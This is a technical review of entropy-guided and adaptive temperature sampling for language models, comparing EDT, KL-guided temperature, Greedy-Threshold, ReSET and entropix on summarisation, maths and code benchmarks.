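Here q is the quality score, d is self-BLEU, Q and D are their highest values, and ω = Q/D. A second version, EDA-range, measures both distances relative to the range of scores seen in the experiments. Lower is better for both versions. The table gives the best score for each method, including KL-guided temperature, an earlier dynamic method.

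| Task | EDA: fixed | EDA: KL-guided | EDA: EDT | EDA-range: fixed | EDA-range: KL-guided | EDA-range: EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 12.19 | 12.18 | 11.61 | 32.55 | 32.35 | 28.80 |
| QuAC | 16.01 | 16.15 | 16.24 | 26.37 | 22.31 | 18.34 |
| MS MARCO | 12.44 | 12.66 | 12.15 | 35.82 | 35.69 | 29.49 |
| Translation | 19.73 | 19.94 | 19.60 | 43.85 | 43.86 | 41.89 |

EDT had the best EDA on three tasks and the worst on QuAC. It had the best EDA-range on all four tasks, and by a larger margin. But EDA-range depends on the worst results in the experiment, so adding one bad setting to the comparison would change every method's score.

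The best θ can also depend on which score is used. On MS MARCO with T₀ = 1, EDA was best at θ = 1 (12.35) and much worse at θ = 5 (16.57), while EDA-range was best at θ = 5, the largest value tried. Even at θ = 1, EDT's EDA score was only slightly better than the best fixed temperature's 12.44. EDT also had a tuning advantage, since it has two settings to search over and a fixed temperature has one. The paper specifies top-p at 0.95 only for the dynamic methods, so if the fixed-temperature runs didn't use it, truncation could account for some of the difference.

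Two variants help show what entropy contributes. The first set one temperature for the whole summary from the entropy of its first token, and its EDA of 12.30 was slightly worse than that of a fixed temperature. The second, tested on MS MARCO, replaced entropy with √(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the top-token probability, and scored 12.41, against 12.15 for entropy. Entropy did slightly better than this simpler measure, but both scored close to the fixed temperature.

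The EDT tests measured a trade-off between quality and diversity, and they scored quality by wording shared with a reference text rather than by correctness. For the paper's example, a news article about former Brazilian president Michel Temer, five EDT summaries averaged 24.69 on ROUGE-L and five fixed-temperature summaries averaged 15.00. One EDT summary falsely states that Temer has died, and another says he has been sentenced to nine years in prison, though the reference mentions only charges and an arrest. The fixed-temperature summaries contain similar errors, so EDT's higher score reflects shorter text and wording closer to the reference.

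That example used T₀ = 0.7 and θ = 20, the best setting for summaries as measured by EDA-range. If the entropy is in nats, a step with an entropy of 2 gets a temperature of only 0.08, and even an entropy of 5 gives only 0.29. The suggested starting values produce a very different rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single setting works for all tasks.

### Related rules

EDT is a simplified version of KL-guided temperature, which Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, designed for answers that should follow a source document. The program computes the next-token distribution twice, as p with the document and as q without it. It then sets

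T = T₀ × (1/2)^(KL(p‖q)/σ).

The KL divergence measures how much p differs from q, and T halves each time the divergence grows by σ. The rule therefore lowers the temperature at steps where the document changes the prediction. Entropy can't identify those steps, because a model can be as confident copying a date from the document as recalling a wrong one from training. Chang and colleagues report better results than top-k and top-p on conversational question answering and summarisation. Their method runs a second model in parallel, and EDT saves about half the memory by not using one.

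Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hot or Cold?*, set the temperature for code generation by each token's position. They measured how hard each token of correct Python programs was for a model to predict, and found that the hardest tokens tended to come at the start of an indented block, where the model has to decide what the code does next. Their method, AdapT, uses a higher temperature for the first token of each block than for all other tokens. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it raised CodeGeeX-13B's pass@15 from 36.0% at the best of four fixed temperatures to 40.9%. For CodeGen-2B, it tied with the best fixed temperature at 43.9%.

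The gains mostly disappear when the model gets only one attempt. Across three models and two benchmarks, AdapT's pass@1 was higher than greedy decoding's in three cases and lower in three. These results came from settings close to greedy, with temperatures of at most 0.3 at the start of a block and 0.1 elsewhere. AdapT is good evidence that well-placed randomness helps when a program can run several attempts against tests, but not that it makes a single attempt more reliable.

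Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, used entropy to detect repetitive or incoherent text. They ran models over human-written text and found that entropy, averaged over a few neighbouring steps, stayed within a narrow, nearly flat band. Greedy decoding of open-ended text fell far below the band, and sampling at a high temperature rose above it. Across decoding methods for GPT-2 XL, time spent outside the band correlated at −0.92 with Mauve, an automatic score for how closely generated text resembles human text. Time spent below the band correlated at 0.96 with repetition.

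Arora and colleagues' entropy-aware decoding is greedy most of the time but is designed to keep entropy inside the band, a goal similar to that of the feedback controllers discussed later. It treats a long fall in entropy as a warning sign, whereas EDT responds to low entropy by lowering the temperature further. EDT could therefore reinforce a repetitive loop in a story. The risk is smaller in summarisation and translation, where Arora and colleagues found that even beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence, mostly stayed within the band.

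Hobbyists who run models on their own computers developed dynamic temperature separately. *Dynamic Temperature Sampling (for better Creativity & Coherency in Large Language Models)*, which the developer kalomaze posted in October 2023, describes three versions. The first set the temperature from the top-token probability, and the second from entropy. The third used the sum of squared probabilities, which Tan and colleagues later made the cutoff in p-less sampling. Kalomaze preferred the third version because improbable tokens hardly affect the sum, but called any improvement in problem solving "currently unproven".

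The entropy version passed from a program called koboldcpp into llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. The user sets a minimum temperature, a maximum and an exponent, which is 1 by default:

T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) × (H/H_max)^exponent.

H_max is the logarithm of the number of candidate tokens. Unlike EDT, this rule can set the temperature well above ordinary values at uncertain steps. With a range of 0 to 2, the Australian distribution gets a temperature of 1.24. But if the candidates are instead a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with negligible probability outside the same five cities, H_max rises from 1.61 to 11.5 and the temperature drops to 0.17. Truncation changes the number of candidates, so anyone using this sampler should fix the truncation settings before tuning the temperature range.

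### Tests on mathematics and code

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) tested EDT on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B in *Control the Temperature*. They varied the temperature, plotted accuracy against the diversity of the correct solutions, and measured the area under the curve (higher is better). EDT scored lower than min-p on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems generated from templates (0.36 against 0.40), on competition prealgebra (0.24 against 0.25), and on GSM8K. They tried only two values of θ, so more tuning might have helped EDT. A version that decoded greedily below an entropy threshold and sampled at full temperature above it did no better than EDT. *ReSET* (2026) tests a similar two-temperature rule.

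One example shows why EDT has little effect on this kind of problem. A pair of football boots costs two-thirds of 30, and the model gives the correct "20" a probability of 68% and the incorrect "30" 32%. The entropy is 0.63 nats, so EDT with T₀ = 0.6 and θ = 0.1 sets T to 0.58. The wrong price then has a probability of 21.4%, compared with 22.2% at a fixed temperature of 0.6.

Troshin and colleagues did better with a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and switches to greedy decoding where sampling is likely to spoil a correct answer. It scored 0.47 on GSM-Symbolic and 0.30 on prealgebra, but these scores still measure a trade-off. The gap between the classifier and min-p was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below, which a user who wants one correct answer would probably choose.

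Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*. They left the language model Qwen3-4B unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that chooses a temperature at each token, rewarding it for correct final answers. The full controller receives the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its pass@1 was up to 10.2% better than the best static strategy with the same token budget, and exceeded 80%. A controller given only entropy reached 72.03%, about the same as static decoding.

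This is the best evidence here on whether entropy is a good guide to temperature, because the controller could learn any relation between the two and still gained almost nothing. However, the evidence comes from only one model and one benchmark. Some of the full controller's advantage may also come from finishing within the token budget, which matters less to a user without a tight limit.

Other learned rules gained less or also changed the model. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) learned a temperature for each token from internal states, and a 4B model gained 4.17% on AIME 2024 but only 0.7% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so with eight samples for each, 4.17% is ten more correct answers out of 240. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) varied the temperature by token during reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored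 0.235 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.180 after training at a fixed temperature of 1, but its pass@256 was lower. The gain came from training, so it doesn't show that the same rule would help a finished model.

*DecoRTL* (2025) generates hardware designs and adapts the temperature to the syntax. With CodeLlama 7B, 25.6% of the designs worked, compared with 18.5% to 19.2% at fixed temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As with AdapT, the benefit comes from using the structure of the code. The comparison leaves out temperatures below 0.5, which often work best for code when only one attempt counts.

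Tuning the fixed temperature can matter more than the choice of adaptive rule. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent on 100 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. At a temperature of 1, five sampling rules each resolved between 33 and 37 issues, with no significant differences. One of them was Top-H, which chooses its cutoff by limiting the entropy of the tokens it keeps. At 1.5, min-p resolved 50 issues, Top-H 25 and top-p only 1. Comparing the rules only at 1.5 would make Top-H look far better than top-p, although at 1 Top-H resolved three fewer issues than top-p.

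Tuning has the same effect with majority voting. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) compared dynamic and fixed temperatures on GSM8K and MATH. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the dynamic method scored 0 to 0.7 points higher on average over the settings tried. When each method used its best setting, the difference was at most 0.3 points and was zero in four of six comparisons. Dynamic temperature mainly helped when the starting temperature was too low or too high, so it is useful to someone who can't tune the temperature.

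*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise found that using different temperatures for different samples gave only modest gains in pass@k over a single temperature tuned for that number of samples. Entropy can help find that temperature. As the temperature rises, a model's average entropy grows slowly at first and then rapidly. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that the turning point is close to the best temperature for majority voting. Measuring this curve doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a designer can use it to set a fair fixed-temperature baseline before testing more complicated methods.

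Theory also helps explain why a fixed temperature is hard to beat. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) proves that if a model's probabilities for complete answers are well calibrated, the best decoder raises each answer's probability to a fixed power and rescales the results. Ordinary temperature sampling approximates this by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T, one token at a time. It ignores how the possible continuations differ between candidate tokens, so the approximation is close only when those differences are small. An adaptive rule therefore has the most to gain where calibration is poor or the differences are large, but the entropy of the next token doesn't measure either of these.

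In *FLEET*, Streltsov and Vitko (2026) object to adaptive temperature itself. When the right token is not the one the model ranks first, a higher temperature makes it more likely, but also makes the other wrong candidates more likely. Their method uses entropy only to find the steps where a choice matters. It then uses the results of earlier attempts at the same problem to lower the scores of tokens that led to failures. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised pass@32 from 59.9% to 66.2% with the same budget as repeated sampling. Unlike a change in temperature, the method can change which token ranks first, but it needs tests or a reward model to judge each attempt.

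## Sampling less where the model is unsure

EDT keeps the temperature near its maximum where entropy is high. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*. They say that when a problem has one right answer, a model is usually uncertain because it can't identify the correct next token, so sampling mostly adds mistakes. One bad token can then lead to more errors in the rest of the solution. They propose sampling only where lower-ranked tokens have a fair chance of being right, and taking the top token everywhere else.

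They also point out that existing methods conflict. EDT and min-p leave more candidates open at uncertain steps, while other methods discard finished solutions that contain uncertain steps. If low certainty is a sign of error, EDT and min-p produce more of the solutions that the other methods discard.

### The calibration grid

To find out which tokens have a fair chance of being right, Li and colleagues run the model over reference solutions. At each position the model gets the reference text so far and predicts the next token. The program records the top-token probability, which falls into one of ten equal bins, and the rank that the model gave to the reference token. For bin m and rank r, the grid then holds two numbers:

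- p̂(m, r), the average probability of the rank-r token at positions in bin m;
- ĉ(m, r), the share of positions in bin m where the reference token has rank r.

They call ĉ rank-wise correctness. In a five-bin grid for a small Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, where the top token's probability was above 0.8, that token matched the reference at 90.7% of positions and the second token matched at 3.9%.

Multiplying the two numbers and adding over ranks gives an expected accuracy for each bin,

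C(m) = Σᵣ p̂(m, r) · ĉ(m, r),

which is roughly the chance that a sampled token matches the reference. It rose with the top-token probability along similar curves for models of different sizes. Larger models had more of their steps in the highest bin.

Building the grid requires worked answers but no training, and the answers can come from outside the target task. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a grid built from general instruction data gave a maj@8 of 40.1%, compared with 41.0% for one built from GSM8K's own training problems.

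### Three sampling rules

Greedy-Threshold takes the top token if its probability is below 0.3, and otherwise samples from the whole distribution. It therefore takes the top token automatically only where entropy is above 1.20 nats, the surprisal of a token with a probability of 0.3.

Calibrated-TopK is top-k sampling with a different k for each bin:

K(m) = the largest r for which ĉ(m, r) ≥ 0.05.

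If no rank qualifies, it takes the top token. With the five-bin figures above, only the top token qualifies when its probability exceeds 0.8.

Calibrated-ε replaces the bins with a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the grid values, log₁₀ ĉ ≈ A + B log₁₀ p̂. A token with probability p then has a predicted correctness of 10^A · p^B, and the rule keeps every token for which this is at least 0.05. Solving for p gives

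p ≥ (0.05 / 10^A)^(1/B),

which is the same cutoff at every step. Calibrated-ε is therefore a version of ε-sampling, an older rule that keeps all tokens above a fixed probability ε. The calibration data only choose the value of ε. Li and colleagues also test plain ε-sampling with ε = 0.05, far above the values below 0.001 that were usual before.

The table shows how often each rule picks the top token at three invented steps. EDT uses the settings from their comparison (T₀ = 0.7, θ = 1).

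| Step | Unrestricted, T = 1 | Greedy-Threshold | ε-sampling | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: 0.95, and 50 others at 0.001 each | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Australian capital: 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | 64% | 64% | 67% | 83% |
| Very uncertain: 0.28, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 28% | 100% | 29% | 36% |

Only Greedy-Threshold directly applies the argument for sampling less at uncertain steps. It leaves sampling unchanged at the confident step, so over 100 such steps it would almost certainly draw at least one stray token. ε-sampling and EDT prevent those stray tokens but still sample at the very uncertain step.

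### Results on short problems

On GSM8K, preventing slips at confident steps seems to matter much more than avoiding randomness at uncertain ones. The scores are for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and every method except EDT and the one in the last row uses a temperature of 1.

| Method | 0.5B, maj@8 | 0.5B, maj@32 | 1.5B, maj@8 | 1.5B, maj@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 30.2 | 38.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
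| Greedy-Threshold | 31.2 | 40.6 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Top-p | 35.5 | 43.6 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| Min-p | 38.7 | 46.6 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| ε-sampling | 39.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| Calibrated-TopK | 39.3 | 47.1 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| EDT | 40.2 | 46.7 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Calibrated-ε | 40.8 | 47.1 | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Unrestricted, T = 0.6 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 73.7 | 76.9 |

Greedy-Threshold raised the smaller model's maj@8 by 1.0 point, while the rules that act at every step raised it by 5 to 11 points. The pattern was similar on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the 0.5B model's maj@8 rose from 17.9% to 20.8% with Greedy-Threshold and to 30.6% with Calibrated-ε.

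The gains from Greedy-Threshold shrink as models grow. For the 3B model on GSM8K they ranged from −0.1 to +0.2 points, and for the 14B and 32B models from −0.2 to +0.3. Larger models have fewer steps where the top token's probability is below 0.3, and their scores leave less room for improvement.

The ranking of the best methods is not reliable. The 0.6-point gap between EDT and Calibrated-ε at maj@8 is about eight of the 1,319 test problems. Li and colleagues also report two maj@32 scores for EDT with the 1.5B model, 77.0% in one comparison and 78.9% in another, and the higher score would put EDT ahead of Calibrated-ε.

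Calibration can also fail. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Calibrated-ε gave the 0.5B model a pass@32 of 57.8%, about the same as unrestricted sampling (57.6%) and well below min-p and EDT (both 65.0%). The fitted line was less accurate on MBPP, and varied samples help pass@32.

### Why EDT also scores well

EDT samples most freely at the steps where Li and colleagues want no sampling at all, but at both uncertain and confident steps it is less random than unrestricted sampling. With T₀ = 0.7 and θ = 1, its temperature is 0.56 at an entropy of 1 nat and 0.63 at 2 nats, and it can never exceed 0.7. The rival methods ran at 1, so EDT's score is not a clear counterexample.

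The last row of the table suggests that most of EDT's advantage over unrestricted sampling comes from a lower temperature, which doesn't require measuring entropy. With the smaller model, a fixed temperature of 0.6 scored 40.7% at maj@8, half a point above EDT. With the 1.5B model, EDT was 1.2 points ahead. The new rules also help less at 0.6. When Li and colleagues ran them at that temperature with adjusted thresholds, the best maj@8 was 0.7 points above plain sampling for both models.

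Adding Greedy-Threshold to EDT tests whether EDT's remaining randomness at very uncertain steps does harm. The addition changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.2 points across the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, so at these temperatures it hardly matters whether the program samples at those steps. Greedy-Threshold may also have applied less often than at a temperature of 1, because lowering the temperature raises the probability of some top tokens above 0.3.

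*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), a follow-up with the same senior author, confirms that a low fixed temperature performs well. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods, including top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, on six benchmarks. Even with the best setting for each method chosen in hindsight, none reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25 across the benchmarks. They did not test Greedy-Threshold or the calibrated rules, but the result makes a low fixed temperature the baseline that those rules have to beat.

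### Results on long solutions

Greedy-Threshold did better on long solutions. Li and colleagues tested it with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at its recommended temperature of 1. They drew 32 solutions per problem and averaged three runs.

| Measure | AIME 2025, unrestricted | AIME 2025, Greedy-Threshold | AIME 2024, unrestricted | AIME 2024, Greedy-Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
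| Pass rate | 56.1 | 59.9 | 48.7 | 55.2 |
| Maj@4 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 77.3 |
| Maj@8 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Maj@32 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Pass@32 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 94.0 |

The rise in the pass rate is the best evidence for their argument, because it comes from a capable model and is based on final answers. A solution of many thousands of tokens probably includes several very uncertain steps even if such steps are rare, which may be why this model improved and the 3B model on GSM8K did not. The loss of variety did not lower pass@32 here.

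However, there is almost no gain when taking the majority of 32 answers, and the maj@4 score on AIME 2025 fell by 4.3 points. With 30 problems and three runs, that fall is about four more wrong majorities out of 90, and the gain at maj@32 is one more correct majority. ε-sampling left the pass rate unchanged at 56.1% on the 2025 problems but raised it to 54.9% on the 2024 ones. The experiment did not test a lower fixed temperature, which accounted for most of the improvement on GSM8K.

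### The middle of the range

Li and colleagues also tested where randomness is useful. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B decode GSM8K solutions greedily except at steps where the top-token probability fell in one chosen bin. At those steps, it sampled from the full distribution. Majority-vote accuracy rose most when the model sampled at steps with a top-token probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Sampling only in the lowest bin did not improve accuracy and produced few different answers.

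The result for the lowest bin shows neither benefit nor harm, perhaps mainly because steps that uncertain hardly occur. In the GSM8K calibration data, 0% of positions fell in the lowest of the ten bins. In a sample solution from the paper, the model's certainty drops that far only after it has given its answer and started generating another practice question.

Wang and colleagues found that AIME scores fell when they lowered the temperature at tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, which is about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. Any step where the top token has a probability of 0.6 or less exceeds that threshold, so the change affected all the middle-bin steps, where Li and colleagues found sampling most useful. Greedy-Threshold leaves those steps alone. Both groups can be right if randomness helps in the middle bins and does harm only where the top token's probability is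 below 0.3, but Wang and colleagues did not test that lowest range separately.

A sweep of the threshold complicates this account. The best threshold was 0.3 with 128 samples per problem but 0.6 with 32, and a threshold of 0.6 forces the model to choose the top token throughout the middle range. The model could still sample freely at all steps above the threshold, which added some variety. Randomness in the middle bins is therefore valuable when every other step is greedy, but randomness at other steps can partly replace it.

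### What counts as a wrong token

In the calibration grid, a token is correct only if it matches the reference solution. If the reference is "The cleats cost 20" and the model begins with "So", that token counts as an error, even if the model goes on to give the right price.

This would make expected accuracy fall as the model becomes less certain, even if the model never made a mistake. Suppose a sentence can begin in four equally good ways, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.25. The reference uses each opening a quarter of the time, so C is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the grid records an accuracy of 25% even though none of the four openings is wrong.

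Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in creative writing as in mathematics, with correctness lower at lower certainty and lower rank. For reference text, they used the preferred story from each pair in a collection called LitBench. Because the pattern also appears in stories, which have no single correct next word, the grid can't show whether low certainty in mathematics comes from ignorance or from a choice of wording.

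Their partial answer is that most words that open a sentence in the sample GSM8K solution had a probability of at least 0.3, so Greedy-Threshold would not affect them. But that is one solution from one small model. In the football puzzle described earlier, Greedy-Threshold would act on the harmless opening "At", which had a probability below 0.3, but not on the actual mistake, "left".

The sampling experiments avoid the problem because they score final answers, which don't depend on wording. Greedy-Threshold's gains over unrestricted sampling show that randomness below 0.3 does some harm at a temperature of 1. The harm could come from unlikely tokens in the tail or from the plausible second and third choices. Min-p already removes most of the tail, but adding Greedy-Threshold to it still raised the 1.5B model's scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points, so the plausible choices seem to do some harm as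 well, at least in that model. The effect on the 3B model was again close to zero.

Troshin and colleagues measured the harm from sampling at individual tokens without using a reference text. They defined sampling risk at a position as the accuracy of continuing greedily from there, minus the expected accuracy of sampling one token and then continuing greedily. They calculated it for 100 GSM-Symbolic solutions, at positions where the model's top token was a whole number. Risk tended to be higher where entropy was higher.

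Part of that correlation is automatic, because when entropy is near zero, sampling almost always picks the greedy token and the risk has to be near zero too. The measurement also used only solutions that greedy decoding got right, so sampling could introduce errors but not correct any. It supports taking the top token at a number the model is unsure of when that token is right. It doesn't cover cases where the top token is wrong, and in the restart experiments described earlier, new continuations from uncertain passages corrected some wrong solutions.

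Whether low certainty signals error also depends on the temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that, for Qwen3-4B on the easy and medium problems of AIME 2025, correct solutions had lower average entropy than wrong ones at high temperatures but higher entropy at low temperatures. On hard problems, correct solutions did not necessarily have low entropy. A certainty threshold tuned at a temperature of 1 may therefore be unreliable at 0.3.

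### Which half of a temperature rule does the work

A rule that sets the temperature from entropy can lower it at confident steps, raise it at uncertain ones, or do both. *ReSET* provides evidence on both adjustments, using reasoning models compressed to 4-bit numbers so that they run faster. This compression makes errors at confident steps more likely. In one example, the correct word, "three", was still the most probable token, but "four" had become probable enough to be sampled occasionally.

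The first experiment used a fixed entropy threshold of about 0.6 nats, with one temperature for tokens below it and another for tokens above it. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, a 4-bit 7B model improved consistently as the temperature for low-entropy tokens fell. Changing the temperature for high-entropy tokens brought little benefit beyond that of a moderate increase.

*ReSET* then explains why a fixed threshold misses some of the tokens that need cooling. It divides a solution into steps at blank lines and averages the token entropy within each. In one solution, the average was 0.3 nats in one step and 0.9 in another. Digits and connecting words both had higher entropy in uncertain steps. A fixed threshold would therefore give the high temperature to a digit with an entropy of 0.7 nats in a step that averages 0.9, although the digit is one of the more certain tokens in that step.

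The proposed rule changes the threshold to suit the step:

1. If the step's average entropy is at or below the average for the solution so far, the threshold stays at its fixed value.
2. If the step's average is higher, that average becomes the threshold.
3. Tokens below the threshold get the low temperature and all others the high one, normally 1.0.

The digit in the example now falls below a threshold of 0.9, so it gets the low temperature. The program can't compute a step's average until the step ends, so it starts each step with the average over the last 32 tokens and then switches to the average since the step began.

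Five 4-bit models averaged 59.9% on 120 AIME problems at a fixed temperature of 0.6, 60.9% with the fixed threshold and 62.5% with the step-based rule. The uncompressed models scored 65.1%. The 62.5% result uses a different low temperature for each model. *ReSET* describes choosing these temperatures on separate calibration problems, but each model's reported score equals its best score among the four settings on the test problems. With one low temperature for all models, the step-based rule averaged between 61.2% and 61.6%, less than a point above the fixed threshold.

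A further sweep, which held the low temperature at 0.1 and varied the high one, suggests the opposite of the 7B experiment. The averages below cover the same five models.

| Low temperature | High temperature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 61.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 61.6% |

Cooling alone produced no average gain. Results improved only when the uncertain tokens were also sampled at a higher temperature. No run heated the uncertain tokens while leaving the others at 0.6, so the heating may work only because the cooling protects the digits. The result may also be specific to 4-bit models. Compression lowered the entropy of the most uncertain tokens in uncertain steps, and a higher temperature may only restore the entropy that compression removed.

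The starting temperature probably explains much of the disagreement. The GSM8K comparison started from a temperature of 1 with no truncation, where slips at confident steps are common and any rule that prevents them raises accuracy a lot. The tests of 4-bit models started from 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, which already prevents most slips, so further cooling had fewer left to prevent. Wang and colleagues started from 1 with an uncompressed reasoning model and found that a moderately higher temperature at uncertain tokens improved its AIME scores.

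Together, the experiments suggest a rule that none of these studies tried. It would sample at a low temperature when the model is confident and at a moderate one when the top token's probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it would always pick the top token when that probability is below 0.3.

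## Switching strategies by fixed thresholds, as entropix does

Entropix, an open-source sampler, also changes its behaviour at fixed levels of certainty, but has a wider range of responses than the previous rule. It compares entropy and varentropy with a few fixed values, then takes the top token, samples more widely or inserts a token meant to start further reasoning. It became well known in autumn 2024 without a published benchmark, so the best way to judge it is to run ordinary distributions through its rules.

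### The demonstration that spread it

The pseudonymous developer xjdr-alt released entropix soon after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. In the project's README, xjdr-alt wrote that the aim was to simulate "something similar to o1's CoT" (chain of thought) by using more computation during generation. Entropix replaces the sampler and leaves the model unchanged. The installation instructions use Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models then available.

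One output, which Kellogg reproduces in *What is entropix doing?*, did much to spread the idea. The 1B model was asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, a question that many much bigger models got wrong, perhaps because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. The model added 0.1 to each number, got 10 and 9.21, and concluded that 9.9 was larger. The argument is odd but valid, because adding the same amount to both numbers doesn't change their order.

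This is a single output on a question with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. To tell whether the sampler helped, we would need to know how often the same model answers correctly with ordinary decoding.

Developers ported entropix to other hardware and models within days, Durner reported at the time in *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"*. One of them, Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, ran it on a 360-million-parameter model. Langlais liked the goal of making tiny models more stable without losing their creativity, but told Durner that the method "definitely needs more testing".

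### The four cases as designed

| Entropy | Varentropy | Response | Kellogg's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Take the top token | The next step is clear |
| Low | High | Branch: follow several paths and keep the best | The model is certain now but may go wrong a few tokens later |
| High | Low | Insert a pause or reasoning token | The model is uncertain but could become certain |
| High | High | Resample | The model is lost and should draw again |

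The explanations of varentropy don't follow from its formula. Kellogg compares varentropy to a slope that leads towards lower entropy, but the program computes it from the current distribution alone, which doesn't directly measure later steps. In the Hacker News discussion *Detecting when LLMs are uncertain*, trq_ gives a set of synonyms as an example of low entropy and high varentropy, but two equally likely synonyms have a varentropy of zero. xjdr-alt associates high varentropy with "vastly different futures", which is nearly the opposite of synonyms.

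### What the early code did

The early code by xjdr-alt implemented the four cases with the conditions below, where H is entropy, V is varentropy and T is the temperature the user chooses.

| Case | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | H < 0.1 and V < 0.1 | Takes the most probable token |
| Branch | H < 5 and V > 5 | Multiplies T by at least 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.5; keeps at least five candidates |
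| Pause | H > 3 and V < 0.1 | Inserts token number 2564; if that was already the last token, multiplies T by at least 1.3, up to a maximum of 1.5 |
| Resample | H > 5 and V > 5 | Multiplies T by at least 2 and never lets it fall below 2; lowers the top-p limit, but not below 0.5 |
| Everything else | None of the above | Draws five candidates and keeps the one with the best score |

The multipliers increase with other measures, several of which come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. For example, the resample case multiplies the temperature T by 2 plus half the varentropy of the attention weights. Southbridge Research lists attention entropy and agreement among the signals the sampler uses.

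Despite its name, the branch case widens the sampling range, draws one token and continues along a single path, so there is no second continuation to compare. The resample case also draws only once, and it doesn't go back to an earlier token. The next two sections cover schemes that do branch.

Its temperature of at least 2 does the opposite of what Greedy-Threshold does at very uncertain steps. The lower top-p limit removes some of the added randomness, but often not enough. Suppose one token has a probability of 30% and 10,000 others share the remaining 70% equally. A temperature of 2 lowers that token's probability to 0.65%. A top-p limit of 0.5 would still leave thousands of candidates, unless top-k or min-p removed them.

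The pause case depends on a particular model's tokenizer, because token 2564 stands for different text in other tokenizers. The program checks only the last token for repetition, so it can't insert the pause token twice in a row but can insert it again one token later.

### Running ordinary steps through the thresholds

The thresholds have no stated units, so anyone who copies them should check whether the program computes entropy in nats or bits. Converting from nats to bits multiplies entropy by 1.44 and varentropy by 2.08, because varentropy is an average of squares.

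If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats, or 0.081 bits, both below 0.1. But the varentropy is 0.21 in nats squared and 0.44 in bits squared, both above 0.1. The step therefore fails the test for the top-token rule despite the top token's 99% probability. To pass with one rival, the top token needs a probability of about 0.997 if the program uses nats and 0.999 if it uses bits.

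The table applies the same test to other invented distributions, with values in bits in brackets.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy | Varentropy | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995, and one rival | 0.004 (0.006) | 0.03 (0.06) | Top token |
| 0.99, and one rival | 0.056 (0.081) | 0.21 (0.44) | Everything else |
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 (1.00) | 0 (0) | Everything else |
| The Australian capital | 1.00 (1.44) | 0.75 (1.56) | Everything else |
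| 0.9, and 100 others sharing 0.1 | 0.79 (1.13) | 4.2 (8.7) | Everything else in nats, branch in bits |
| 20 tokens sharing 0.99, and 1,000 others sharing 0.01 | 3.09 (4.46) | 0.72 (1.49) | Everything else |
| 0.3, and 10,000 others sharing 0.7 | 7.06 (10.2) | 14.7 (30.6) | Resample |

Most of these steps, including an even choice between two tokens, fall outside all four named cases. An even choice is the simplest example of a fork, but the branch rule can't detect it, because varentropy with two candidates never exceeds 0.44 in nats squared or 0.91 in bits squared, and the threshold is 5. Reaching 5 takes at least 13 candidates if entropy is measured in bits, or 58 if it is measured in nats. The rule therefore responds to a strong favourite with a long tail of improbable tokens, and then raises the temperature, which makes the tail more likely. In the fifth row, a temperature of 1.2 would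 raise the tail's share of the probability from 10% to 26% before truncation.

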